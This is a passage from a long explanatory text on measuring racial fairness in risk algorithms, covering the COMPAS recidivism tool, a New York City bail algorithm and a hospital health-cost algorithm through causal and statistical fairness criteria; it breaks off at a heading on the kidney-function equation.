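In group 1, the tool correctly flags 30 people. If they make up 75% of everyone it flags in that group, it must flag 40, including 10 of the 50 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group 0, the tool correctly flags 12 people. At the same 75%, it must flag 16, including 4 of the 80 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 5%. To match group 1's rate, the tool would have to flag 12 more people in group 0 who will have no new arrest. Then only 12 of the 28 people flagged in group 0 (43%) would have a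 new arrest, and predictive parity would fail.

The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be a group's re-arrest rate, PPV the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing by the share of people with no new arrest gives

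FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate in two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive rate must differ between them. The exceptions are a tool that makes no false positives and a tool that never flags anyone correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in a study of recidivism prediction.

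Using the scores themselves, without a threshold, does not avoid the conflict. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its re-arrest rate p. Let a be the average score of people who have a new arrest and b the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, or p × (1 − a + b) = b

This can hold for two different values of p only if b = 0 and a = 1. The score would then be a perfect prediction, equal to 1 for everyone who has a new arrest and 0 for everyone who doesn't.

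In Broward County, the difference in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had produced the same false negative rate (37%) and the same re-arrest rate among flagged people (61%) for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the actual 21. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found that a simple model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

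The theorem explains why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides' criteria, but it does not explain why re-arrest rates differ or show whether COMPAS scored similar defendants differently because of race.

### A causal breakdown of the gap

Plečko and Bareinboim used the Broward data to divide the racial gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Their causal graph treats age and sex as confounders that correlate with race but are not effects of it. The mediators are the numbers of juvenile and prior offences and the degree of the current charge. Plečko and Bareinboim allow race to influence these mediators because of bias in policing and criminal justice. Race, the confounders and the mediators can all influence both COMPAS's prediction and re-arrest, and the graph contains no hidden confounders.

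The direct effect here compares white and non-white defendants who have the same age, sex and record, averaged over the mix of records found among white defendants. The indirect effect passes through the record, and the spurious part is due to age and sex. To get 95% intervals, Plečko and Bareinboim repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The results, in percentage points, are:

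| | COMPAS prediction | Recorded re-arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 6.0 (± 3.0) | −0.1 (± 2.6) |
| Indirect effect | 7.7 (± 1.5) | 5.1 (± 1.2) |
| Spurious part | 3.8 (± 1.6) | 3.2 (± 1.5) |
| Total gap | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The table reverses the signs of Plečko and Bareinboim's indirect and spurious parts so that the three parts add up.

In ProPublica's data, the gaps between white and non-white defendants are similar, at about 17 percentage points in the share flagged and 9 in the share re-arrested. But the non-white group includes about 1,000 people who are not Black, many of them Hispanic. COMPAS flagged 27% of them, compared with 35% of white defendants and 59% of Black defendants. The gaps between Black and white defendants are 24 points for flags and 12 for re-arrests, so the direct effect for Black defendants may be larger than 6 points.

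### Testing the paths one by one

Plečko and Bareinboim then apply their business necessity test, which allows no effect along a forbidden path and requires the effect along a permitted path to match the one in the real outcome. They imagine a court that permits differences due to age and sex but forbids the direct and indirect paths. COMPAS fails on both forbidden paths because the effects, 6.0 and 7.7, both differ significantly from zero. It passes on the permitted path because 3.8 and 3.2 do not differ significantly (p = 0.30).

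They then built a predictor that would satisfy this court by adjusting the data to remove the direct and indirect effects of race and training a new model on the result. Its direct effect was −0.7 points (± 1.1), its indirect effect was 0.3 (± 2.0), and the spurious part was 2.8 (± 1.2). This predictor came closer than COMPAS to statistical parity but was less well calibrated.

This trade-off follows from what calibration requires. Suppose being in group 1 raises everyone's chance of re-arrest by 10 percentage points, and a score reflects this fully. Everyone who scores 0.5 then has a 50% chance of re-arrest, but those in group 1 would have had a 40% chance if they had been in group 0. Group membership adds 10 points to their risk, but selecting people by score also picks out people in group 1 whose risk would otherwise be 10 points lower than that of people in group 0 with the same score,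 so the two differences cancel.

If the designer removes the effect from the score, the selection no longer compensates for it. At a score of 0.5, people in group 1 then have a 60% chance of re-arrest and people in group 0 have a 50% chance. Statistical parity holds if the groups don't differ in any other way, but the score is miscalibrated for group 1 by 10 percentage points.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this for graphs without confounders. With x1 and x0 for the two groups, s for the score, and y(x0) and s(x0) for the outcome and score a person would have in group 0, they show that

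P(y | x1, s) − P(y | x0, s) = [P(y(x1) | x1, s) − P(y(x0) | x1, s)] + [P(y(x0) | s(x1)) − P(y(x0) | s(x0))]

The first bracket is the effect of group membership on the real outcome among people in group 1 with score s. The designer does not control the causes of that outcome. The second bracket describes the selection, which the designer does control. Calibration requires the second bracket to cancel the first.

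To see this trade-off in the Broward data, Plečko and Bareinboim trained predictors for four possible rulings on the confounders and mediators. Permitting neither brought the predictions closest to statistical parity, while permitting both made them the best calibrated and most accurate. Permitting only age and sex made little difference.

Comparing flags with real outcomes requires care, though, because a flag is a yes-or-no label and re-arrest risk is a probability. As in the hiring example, a threshold can enlarge an effect. Across all defendants, the re-arrest rate was 61% among those whom COMPAS flagged and 31% among the rest, so a flag corresponds to about 30 more points of risk. A 6-point difference in flags then corresponds to about 2 points of risk, and the whole 17.5-point gap to about 5. Those 5 points are less than the 8.2-point gap in actual re-arrests, so COMPAS can be roughly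 calibrated even though its flags differ so much between the groups.

The choice of units changes the verdict if the court permits the direct path. An effect of 6 points clearly exceeds the outcome's −0.1, but an effect of 2 points is within the margin of error. If the court forbids the direct path, the units do not matter, because the effect should be zero and is nonzero in both.

### Where the direct effect could come from

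Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that COMPAS violates the legal doctrine of disparate treatment because race has a direct effect on its predictions. But Northpointe's published description does not list race as an input. If that description is right, an auditor who changed only the defendant's race would get the same score. The estimated direct effect of 6 points must then come from inputs that are missing from the data or from a statistical model that fits the data badly.

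The public data lack many of the inputs to the general recidivism score. According to Rudin and colleagues, the score combines the defendant's age, their age at first arrest and three sets of questionnaire items. The public data cover all four items about criminal involvement, but none of the 12 about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse. One of the missing questions is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

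Suppose that among defendants with the same age, sex and record, 50% of non-white defendants and 30% of white defendants have no steady job. If COMPAS flags people without a steady job 30 percentage points more often, non-white defendants in this group would be flagged 6 percentage points more often than white defendants (30 × 0.2). An analyst without data on jobs would report this difference as a direct effect of race, although it arises through employment. A court would more naturally treat it as disparate impact, unless someone had chosen the job questions as a proxy for race.

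The estimate for re-arrest suggests that such inputs may not be justified. Non-white defendants did not have more new arrests than white defendants of the same age, sex and record, so the missing inputs seem to widen the gap in scores without a matching difference in re-arrests. But the estimate has an interval of ± 2.6 points, so the data cannot rule out the matching 2-point difference calculated above.

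The other possible explanation is a bad fit, which Rudin and colleagues argue affected ProPublica's regression. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which age has a constant effect per year. Rudin and colleagues checked this by looking at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and few other risk factors. These scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that, rather than at a constant rate.

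ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups, which treats everyone under 25 as having the same age-related risk. Race is correlated with age in these data, so some of the effect of age within each group could look like an effect of race. Plečko and Bareinboim's formula is less vulnerable to this error because it does not assume a particular shape for the effect of age, although they still had to estimate that shape from limited data.

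Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the raw scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For example, the typical error of a linear model fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

As with the mortgage models, a gap that matters to defendants may produce only a small gain in accuracy. If half the defendants are Black, a constant gap of 0.22 points in the raw score would account for exactly this reduction in the linear model's error. For someone under 33, a gap of that size has the same effect on the score as being about four years younger. The small gain in accuracy is therefore compatible with Plečko and Bareinboim's 6 points, and neither analysis shows that COMPAS uses race itself.

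Rudin and colleagues also found that COMPAS scores depended surprisingly little on criminal history. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism, possibly because of a data error. Northpointe replied that its published formula was only an informal description and that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. Rudin, Wang and Coker repeated part of the analysis with arrests in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), and the link to criminal history became somewhat clearer.

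Access to the formula and the questionnaire answers would resolve much of this. Northpointe says that the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring process, but defendants do not. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* adds that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern people's needs and do not affect the risk score. This leaves fewer possible explanations, but outsiders cannot check how much each remaining item contributes to the score.

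### Bounds instead of single estimates

Missing variables can also be hidden confounders, as in the mortgage data. If a defendant's neighbourhood affects both their arrest record and their chance of finding work, the estimated indirect effect could be wrong.

Partial identification deals with this by calculating a range. An analyst considers every causal model compatible with the data and the assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest effects. COMPAS flagged 35% of the white defendants in ProPublica's table. Nobody can observe how many of them it would have flagged if they had been Black. With no assumptions, that number could be anything from none to all of them, so the effect of race lies between −35 and +65 percentage points. Assuming no hidden confounders reduces the range to a single number, while weaker assumptions narrow it less.

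In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim apply this idea to COMPAS. They turn each variable into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the defendant is Black, has more than two prior offences or has a score above 5. Unobserved factors could take any number of values, but they prove that a limited number, such as 17 (2⁴ + 1) for four yes-or-no variables, can represent every possibility. Their program then draws thousands of models that fit the data, calculates the effect in each and reports the middle 95% of the results.

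This middle range is narrower than the full set of possibilities. When the data cannot distinguish between models, the range also depends on how likely the program is to draw each one. An analyst who wants the worst case can use the smallest and largest results instead.

Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to infer a graph from patterns of correlation in the data, rather than assuming the one Plečko and Bareinboim had used. They then removed arrows that made no sense, such as one from prior offences to race. In the resulting graph, no path of arrows leads from race to the score, and hidden common causes produce the whole correlation between them. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction. The spurious part is between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, and the observed gap is 25.4.

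That interval is narrow because, under the graph, the gap can have only one source. For age, the graph allows more possible sources, and the interval for the spurious part runs from −26 to +32 points. The method can measure uncertainty within a graph, or across several graphs if the analyst supplies them, but the researchers used only one graph for each attribute.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis, race causes 13.7 points of the 17.5-point gap, directly or through the defendant's record. In the later analysis, race causes none of the gap, so COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. The studies group defendants differently and use different cut-offs for the score, but their results differ mainly because Plečko and Bareinboim's graph has arrows from race to the record and the score, and the later study's graph does not.

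Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Suppose housing segregation leads a Black family to live in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and their son has two arrests by age 20. An analyst who sees the neighbourhood as a consequence of the son's race will call its effect indirect. Another may point out that the parents' race and address came first and influenced both the son's race and where he grew up, and call the same effect spurious. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect can still be unfair in a risk score, because an algorithm may infer where people live and use it against Black defendants. A court that permitted every spurious effect would miss this kind of unfairness.

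### Re-arrest depends on policing

Judges presumably care about crime, but everything so far treats re-arrest as the outcome that matters. (The data also cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released.) Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) questions whether a tool is unbiased just because it predicts re-arrest equally well for every group. Suppose 60% of each of two groups commit a crime within two years. If police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other, the re-arrest rates are 45% and 30%. A score perfectly calibrated to re-arrest would rate the first group as more dangerous, although the same share of each group commits crimes.

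Policing also affects the inputs. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) points out that a prior record can carry earlier unjust treatment into a prediction even if race is not an input. If a court allows race to affect the score through prior offences, Plečko and Bareinboim's test requires that effect to match the effect of race on re-arrest through prior offences, including any part that biased policing produced. They interpret their 5.1-point indirect effect on re-arrest as a sign of bias in the real world, although their data cannot separate differences in policing from differences in behaviour.

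The direct effect of about zero on re-arrest also does not show that police treat people with similar records alike. Suppose three-quarters of crimes by Black defendants lead to an arrest, but only half of crimes by white defendants do. A Black defendant with three prior arrests has committed about four crimes, and a white defendant with three has committed about six. If each commits as many crimes again, police will arrest each of them about three more times. An analyst who compares people with equal records will find no direct effect of race on re-arrest, because the white defendant's higher rate of offending offsets the Black defendant's higher chance of arrest for each crime.

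Rudin and colleagues agree with a commentator on their work that convictions would be a better measure than arrests or charges. Using convictions would exclude some arrests that prosecutors or courts found baseless, but it would still miss every crime for which police arrested nobody. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises the common use of the COMPAS data as a benchmark for new fairness methods. If the recorded errors depend on whom the police chose to arrest, a method can equalise error rates on these data without making decisions any fairer to defendants.

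## A bail algorithm in New York City

Police influence which crimes lead to an arrest, and judges decide which defendants are released before trial. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have turned up. This is the selective labels problem, which the opening example avoided by assuming that the bank knew what refused applicants would have done. Accuracy and error rates calculated only for released defendants can be misleading.

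### How missing outcomes can hide a gap

Suppose a court handles 100 white and 100 Black defendants. In each group, 40 would commit misconduct if released, meaning that they would miss a court date or get arrested again. Judges decide whom to release, and an auditor later tests an algorithm on the same cases. These are the invented figures for the 40 in each group:

| | Would commit misconduct | Algorithm would release | Judges released | Judges released and algorithm would release |
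|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Black | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The algorithm would release half of these white defendants but only a quarter of the Black ones. The auditor cannot see this because the records include misconduct only for people whom the judges released. Among the defendants with recorded misconduct, the algorithm would release 20 of 40 white defendants and 10 of 20 Black defendants, or 50% of each group. The 25-point gap is missing from the records because the judges detained 20 Black defendants whom the algorithm would also have detained.

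Accuracy calculated from the records is also wrong. Suppose the judges released all 60 of the other defendants in each group, and the algorithm would release 50 of them. The algorithm then classifies 80% of all Black defendants correctly, but only 75% of those in the records (60 of 80).

### Four unknown numbers

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to estimate the gap without knowing what each detained defendant would have done. An auditor can run the algorithm on everyone, so the share t of each group that it would release is known. For each group, the auditor also needs two averages:

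μ = the share who would commit misconduct if released

ρ = the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release

The algorithm's release rates are then

ρ/μ among people who would commit misconduct

(t − ρ)/(1 − μ) among everyone else

The two groups have four unknown numbers between them, a μ and a ρ for each. In the example, μ is 0.4 for both groups, and ρ is 0.2 for white defendants and 0.1 for Black defendants. For the 40% of each group that μ represents, the formulas recover release rates of 50% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. For the other 60%, the rate is 83% in both groups. Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps, weighting each by the share of defendants it applies to, which here gives 25 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 10 percentage points.

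The way judges are assigned makes it possible to estimate the missing numbers, μ and ρ. New York City rotates its bail judges through court shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a good estimate of μ, and ρ would be just as easy to estimate.

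No judge releases everybody, but some come fairly close. Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants, of whom 24% commit misconduct, and another releases 80%, of whom 30% do. The second judge's misconduct rate is higher because lenient judges also release riskier people. A straight line through these two points reaches 36% at a release rate of 100%, so μ is about 0.36. Arnold and colleagues extrapolated in this way from 268 judges, separately for white and Black defendants, and then did the same for ρ.

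### What they found

The data cover 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. The algorithm combines many decision trees, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier trees predicted worst. It uses 38 variables, including age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender. Its threshold was chosen so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges did.

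Among released defendants, 26.6% of white people and 33.2% of Black people committed misconduct. The extrapolated rates for all defendants are higher, at 34.6% and 43.6%.

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, or about 11% of the average release rate. It therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the observed gap. (The abstract gives 77%, which is what 8 points would come to.)

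A simpler regression-based rule, modeled on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, gave similar results. Its total gap was 9.1 points, of which 6.7 points remained between equally risky defendants.

The human judges discriminated somewhat less than the algorithm. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts and periods. Of this gap, 4.2 points (62%) remained when comparing defendants with equal misconduct potential. The algorithm also doesn't seem to have been much more accurate than the judges. In about 22% of all cases, the judges released someone who then committed misconduct. The estimates of ρ imply a figure between 19% and 22% for the algorithm, depending on the extrapolation method.

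Selective labels had little effect on the New York estimate. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimated gap by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An auditor could not have known the effect was this small without doing the extrapolation.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The curve beyond the most lenient judges is a guess, so Arnold and colleagues tried three shapes: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a local fit that gives most weight to judges with high release rates. The overall gap hardly changes. But their estimates also imply a gap for each kind of defendant, and these vary a great deal (in percentage points):

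| Extrapolation | Gap among those who would commit misconduct | Gap among everyone else | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Quadratic | 27 | −2 | 8.0 |
| Local | 16 | 3 | 7.9 |

Arnold and colleagues conclude from the local fit that the discrimination mainly affects people who would commit misconduct. The straight line splits it much more evenly between them and people who would not. The data do little to establish the size of the gap among defendants who would have done nothing wrong, which is the gap many people would object to most strongly.

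The human judges' gap can also be checked with less extrapolation, because the data alone set limits on the Black misconduct rate. The rate for all Black defendants would be 23.1% if none of those detained would have committed misconduct if released, and 53.6% if all of them would have. With the white rate at its extrapolated value of 34.6%, the judges' gap would disappear only if the Black rate were 51.6%, which is close to the maximum and well above the estimate of 43.6%.

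The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. If a judge's manner or the size of the bail made defendants more likely to return to court, the extrapolation would mix that effect with the risk of the people released. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no separate effect of the bail amount.

### What is causal about the result

The intervention in this method is release, and the calculation doesn't involve changing anyone's race, even hypothetically. Detained defendants are assumed to commit no misconduct, so μ is the average effect of release on misconduct. The random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate μ.

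Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, divide causal definitions of fairness along this line. Some concern what would happen to people under different decisions, while others concern what would be decided if people had a different race or sex. (They also prove that rules designed to satisfy either kind usually serve decision-makers' own goals worse than other available rules.)

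Once the missing outcomes are filled in, the measure depends only on race, outcome and recommendation, like the error rates in the COMPAS dispute. So it cannot distinguish the two banks in the opening example. At both banks, about 25 points of the 30-point gap remain between applicants with the same potential to repay, although one bank used group membership and the other used only income.

Arnold and colleagues would accept this, because they want to measure disparate impact however it arises. An experiment with fictitious defendants who differ only in race would miss any disparity that arises through criminal records. Controlling for the record also hides that disparity. When they controlled for defendants' records and charges, the judges' 4.2-point gap shrank by 0.7 points.

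### Is equal risk the right comparison?

Neither a judge nor an algorithm can predict with certainty who would commit misconduct, and since the groups' misconduct rates differ, even a calibrated score would usually produce a gap of this kind, as with COMPAS. Judged by predictive parity instead, the New York algorithm appears, if anything, lenient towards Black defendants. By the local estimates, about 29% of the white defendants it would release would commit misconduct, compared with 31% of the Black defendants. Among those it would detain, the figures are about 56% and 70%, though these are noisy. On this view, the 8-point gap results from imperfect prediction.

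One reply is that better rules may be available. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trace the gap to inputs that differ systematically between people with the same potential outcome. Arrest records that reflect heavy policing could be one such input. Arnold and colleagues measured these differences, removed them from the inputs and corrected for the missing outcomes. The new algorithms eliminated the gap and predicted misconduct more accurately. This matters legally because a practice with a disparate impact is harder to defend if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

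As with COMPAS, the outcome can also be challenged, because about 72% of the recorded misconduct involved a new arrest. New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that policing, housing and employment discrimination may affect misconduct potential, and that their measure holds these fixed. A gap of zero would therefore not show that the bail system was free of discrimination.

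### Counterfactual error rates

The same problem arises when a decision changes the outcome instead of hiding it. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) imagine a model that predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys are tutored, and every tutored pupil passes.

Suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail without help, and the model flags exactly those students. If 20 of the flagged boys pass because they get a tutor, the model's false positive rate is 22% for boys (20 of the 90 who pass) and zero for girls. The model then looks biased against boys, although it correctly predicted who would fail without help.

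Coston and colleagues therefore define error rates by the outcome each person would have had without the intervention. Their counterfactual false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would have been fine without help. Here that rate is zero for both sexes.

Equalising observed error rates can do harm. In a simulation, Coston and colleagues gave one group more of a helpful treatment than the other. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the model's average risk score was 0.50 in both groups. After they adjusted the scores to equalise the observed error rates, this average was 0.42 in the more-treated group and 0.36 in the less-treated group. The adjustment made the less-treated group appear to be at lower risk than the other group, and so less in need of help.

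Coston and colleagues also studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model trained on observed outcomes underestimated the risk to children whom an investigation had helped. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, this model would miss nearly half of the children who were later placed outside their homes. A model that predicts what the risk would be without an investigation would miss 27%. But they had no randomly assigned judges, so they had to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk.

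They reject counterfactuals about the protected attribute for decisions like these. A girl may be likely to fail because her teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy could mean denying her a tutor. The argument is persuasive when the decision is whether to help someone, but weaker when it is whether to detain them. If discrimination has raised a Black defendant's risk, treating them as if they had been white would more often mean releasing them.

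### Principal fairness

Coston and colleagues consider only what would happen without the intervention. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also consider what would happen with it. For bail, this gives four types of defendant. Principal fairness requires that, within each type, the detention rate be the same for every group. In their example it is:

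| Type | Group A | Group B | Detention rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: offends either way | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Preventable: offends only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Safe: offends in neither case | 150 | 200 | 20% |
| Backlash: offends only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |

Coston and colleagues' criterion fails here. It groups the dangerous and preventable types together because both would offend if released. Among people of these two types, 66% in group A are in jail, compared with 62% in group B. The rates differ because group A has more of the dangerous type.

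If detention prevented all misconduct, only the preventable and safe types would exist, and the two criteria would be the same. Arnold and colleagues make that assumption, so an algorithm with no gap in either row of their calculation would satisfy both criteria. Imai and Jiang report that some people in their own data committed new crimes despite being detained. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains how to test experimentally whether showing judges a risk score makes their decisions more equal within each type.

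Nobody can observe a person's type, because each defendant is either released or detained. To estimate the detention rates, Imai and Jiang assume that the data include all the information behind the decisions and that detention never makes anyone more likely to offend, which rules out the backlash type.

A rule can satisfy either principal fairness or counterfactual fairness while violating the other. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, the four types are equally common in two groups, and a rule selects people by a score that tends to be higher in group 1, although group membership does not cause the difference. A single threshold of 0.4 satisfies counterfactual fairness but violates principal fairness, because it selects 84% of group 1 and 36% of group 0 within every type. Raising the threshold to 0.8 for group 1 makes the rate 36% in both groups, which satisfies principal fairness.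 But the rule then violates counterfactual fairness because it uses group membership directly. It would select 60% of the population if everyone were in group 0 and 20% if everyone were in group 1.

### Race and the risk of a wrong decision

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, are also concerned with errors, but they consider the effect of race as well. They write about criminal trials and focus on the error of convicting an innocent person.

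They first argue that unequal error rates need not be unfair. Suppose a trial system convicts everyone whose true chance of guilt is above 50%. In one room, ten people have a 90% chance and ten have a 10% chance. In another, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Each room has about ten innocent people, but the system convicts about one of them in the first room and four in the second. The verdicts don't depend on which room people are in, so no one can complain of being treated unfairly because of their room.

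Equal error rates can also hide bias. Suppose a jury convicts 20% of innocent white defendants and 40% of innocent Black defendants when the evidence looks strong. When the evidence looks weak, it convicts 5% and 10%, respectively. Prosecutors charge white people only on strong evidence, but two-thirds of the innocent Black defendants face weak evidence. The jury then convicts 20% of innocent defendants in each group, even though it convicts innocent Black defendants at twice the rate of innocent white defendants at either level of evidence.

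Di Bello and colleagues propose a principle they call causal equal protection:

P(convicted | do(race = Black), do(guilty = no)) = P(convicted | do(race = white), do(guilty = no))

Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention. The formula requires that race not change an innocent person's risk of conviction. Because it holds guilt fixed, it still allows race to affect verdicts by affecting who commits crimes. Without the two "do"s, it would be the ordinary requirement of equal false positive rates.

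The principle requires only that the combined effect of the remaining paths be zero, so a court may have to consider race. If segregation puts innocent Black people near crime scenes more often, witnesses will misidentify them more often. Di Bello and colleagues would have the court give eyewitness testimony less weight against Black defendants, so that the two effects cancel.

They leave open whether the principle applies outside trials, and it becomes much stricter when applied to bail. Footprints at a crime scene result from the crime, so race can affect this evidence through guilt, which the principle allows. At a bail hearing, the misconduct has not happened yet, so it cannot have produced any of the evidence. Holding misconduct fixed therefore removes no path from race to the decision, and the principle requires race to have no total effect. Except for any spurious part, the algorithm's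 10.4-point gap would count against it, even where the gap reflected real differences in risk.

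## Two medical formulas, for health costs and kidney function

A high risk score can mean jail for a defendant, but in medicine a high score usually brings more care, so a score that is too low puts a patient at a disadvantage. For years, US hospitals used two formulas that treated race in opposite ways. One predicted health costs without using race, and it understated how ill Black patients were. The other used race to make its estimates of kidney function more accurate, but this could delay Black patients' diagnoses and transplants.

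### Patients chosen by predicted cost

Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these algorithms in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

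The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, all of them insured. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target, the outcome its makers trained it to predict, was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

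The formula predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The formula also raised no concern under statistical parity. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections.

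Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

### Two paths from race to cost

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than white patients' care. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care, which is good evidence that at least one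 of these mechanisms is real.

The causal graph therefore has two paths from race to the score:

race → illness → costs → score

race → access to care → costs → score

The path through illness raises Black patients' scores, and the path through access to care lowers them. On average, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. Race was not an input, so its direct effect on the score was zero. The two indirect effects partly cancel, so an auditor who estimated only the total effect of race could easily have missed the problem too. Only a path-specific effect would separate the two paths, and the hospital presumably wants its scores to reflect illness but not access.

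An invented example shows why better predictions would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with six will both cost $12,000. A perfect model of costs correctly gives them the same score, so no test that compares scores with costs can find an error.

Comparing causal paths in the score with causal paths in the outcome has the same weakness, because an accurate score reproduces whatever effects race has on costs. To detect the problem, an auditor needs a second outcome, such as illness, or some knowledge of how costs arise. Kusner and Loftus use this case to illustrate the need for such knowledge in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020). They argue that if access to care has not been recorded, the modeller must work out how ethnicity might affect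 access and how access might affect costs.

### Choosing another target

Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients whom the programme would help most. Identifying them requires estimating the programme's causal effect on each patient, which is hard, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Predicting costs is a reasonable way to approximate need, especially since the programme is partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care goes up.

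To see how much the target matters, they trained three new models in the same way, again without race. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
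| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. Switching the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. Developers cannot use accuracy to decide which target to use, because they have to choose a target before they can measure accuracy.

A simulation in the same research produced a larger increase in the Black share of automatic selections, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new model would achieve.

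Doctors corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A health target still depends on access to care, because someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses. The true gap in illness may therefore be larger than these figures.

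### Race in the kidney equation

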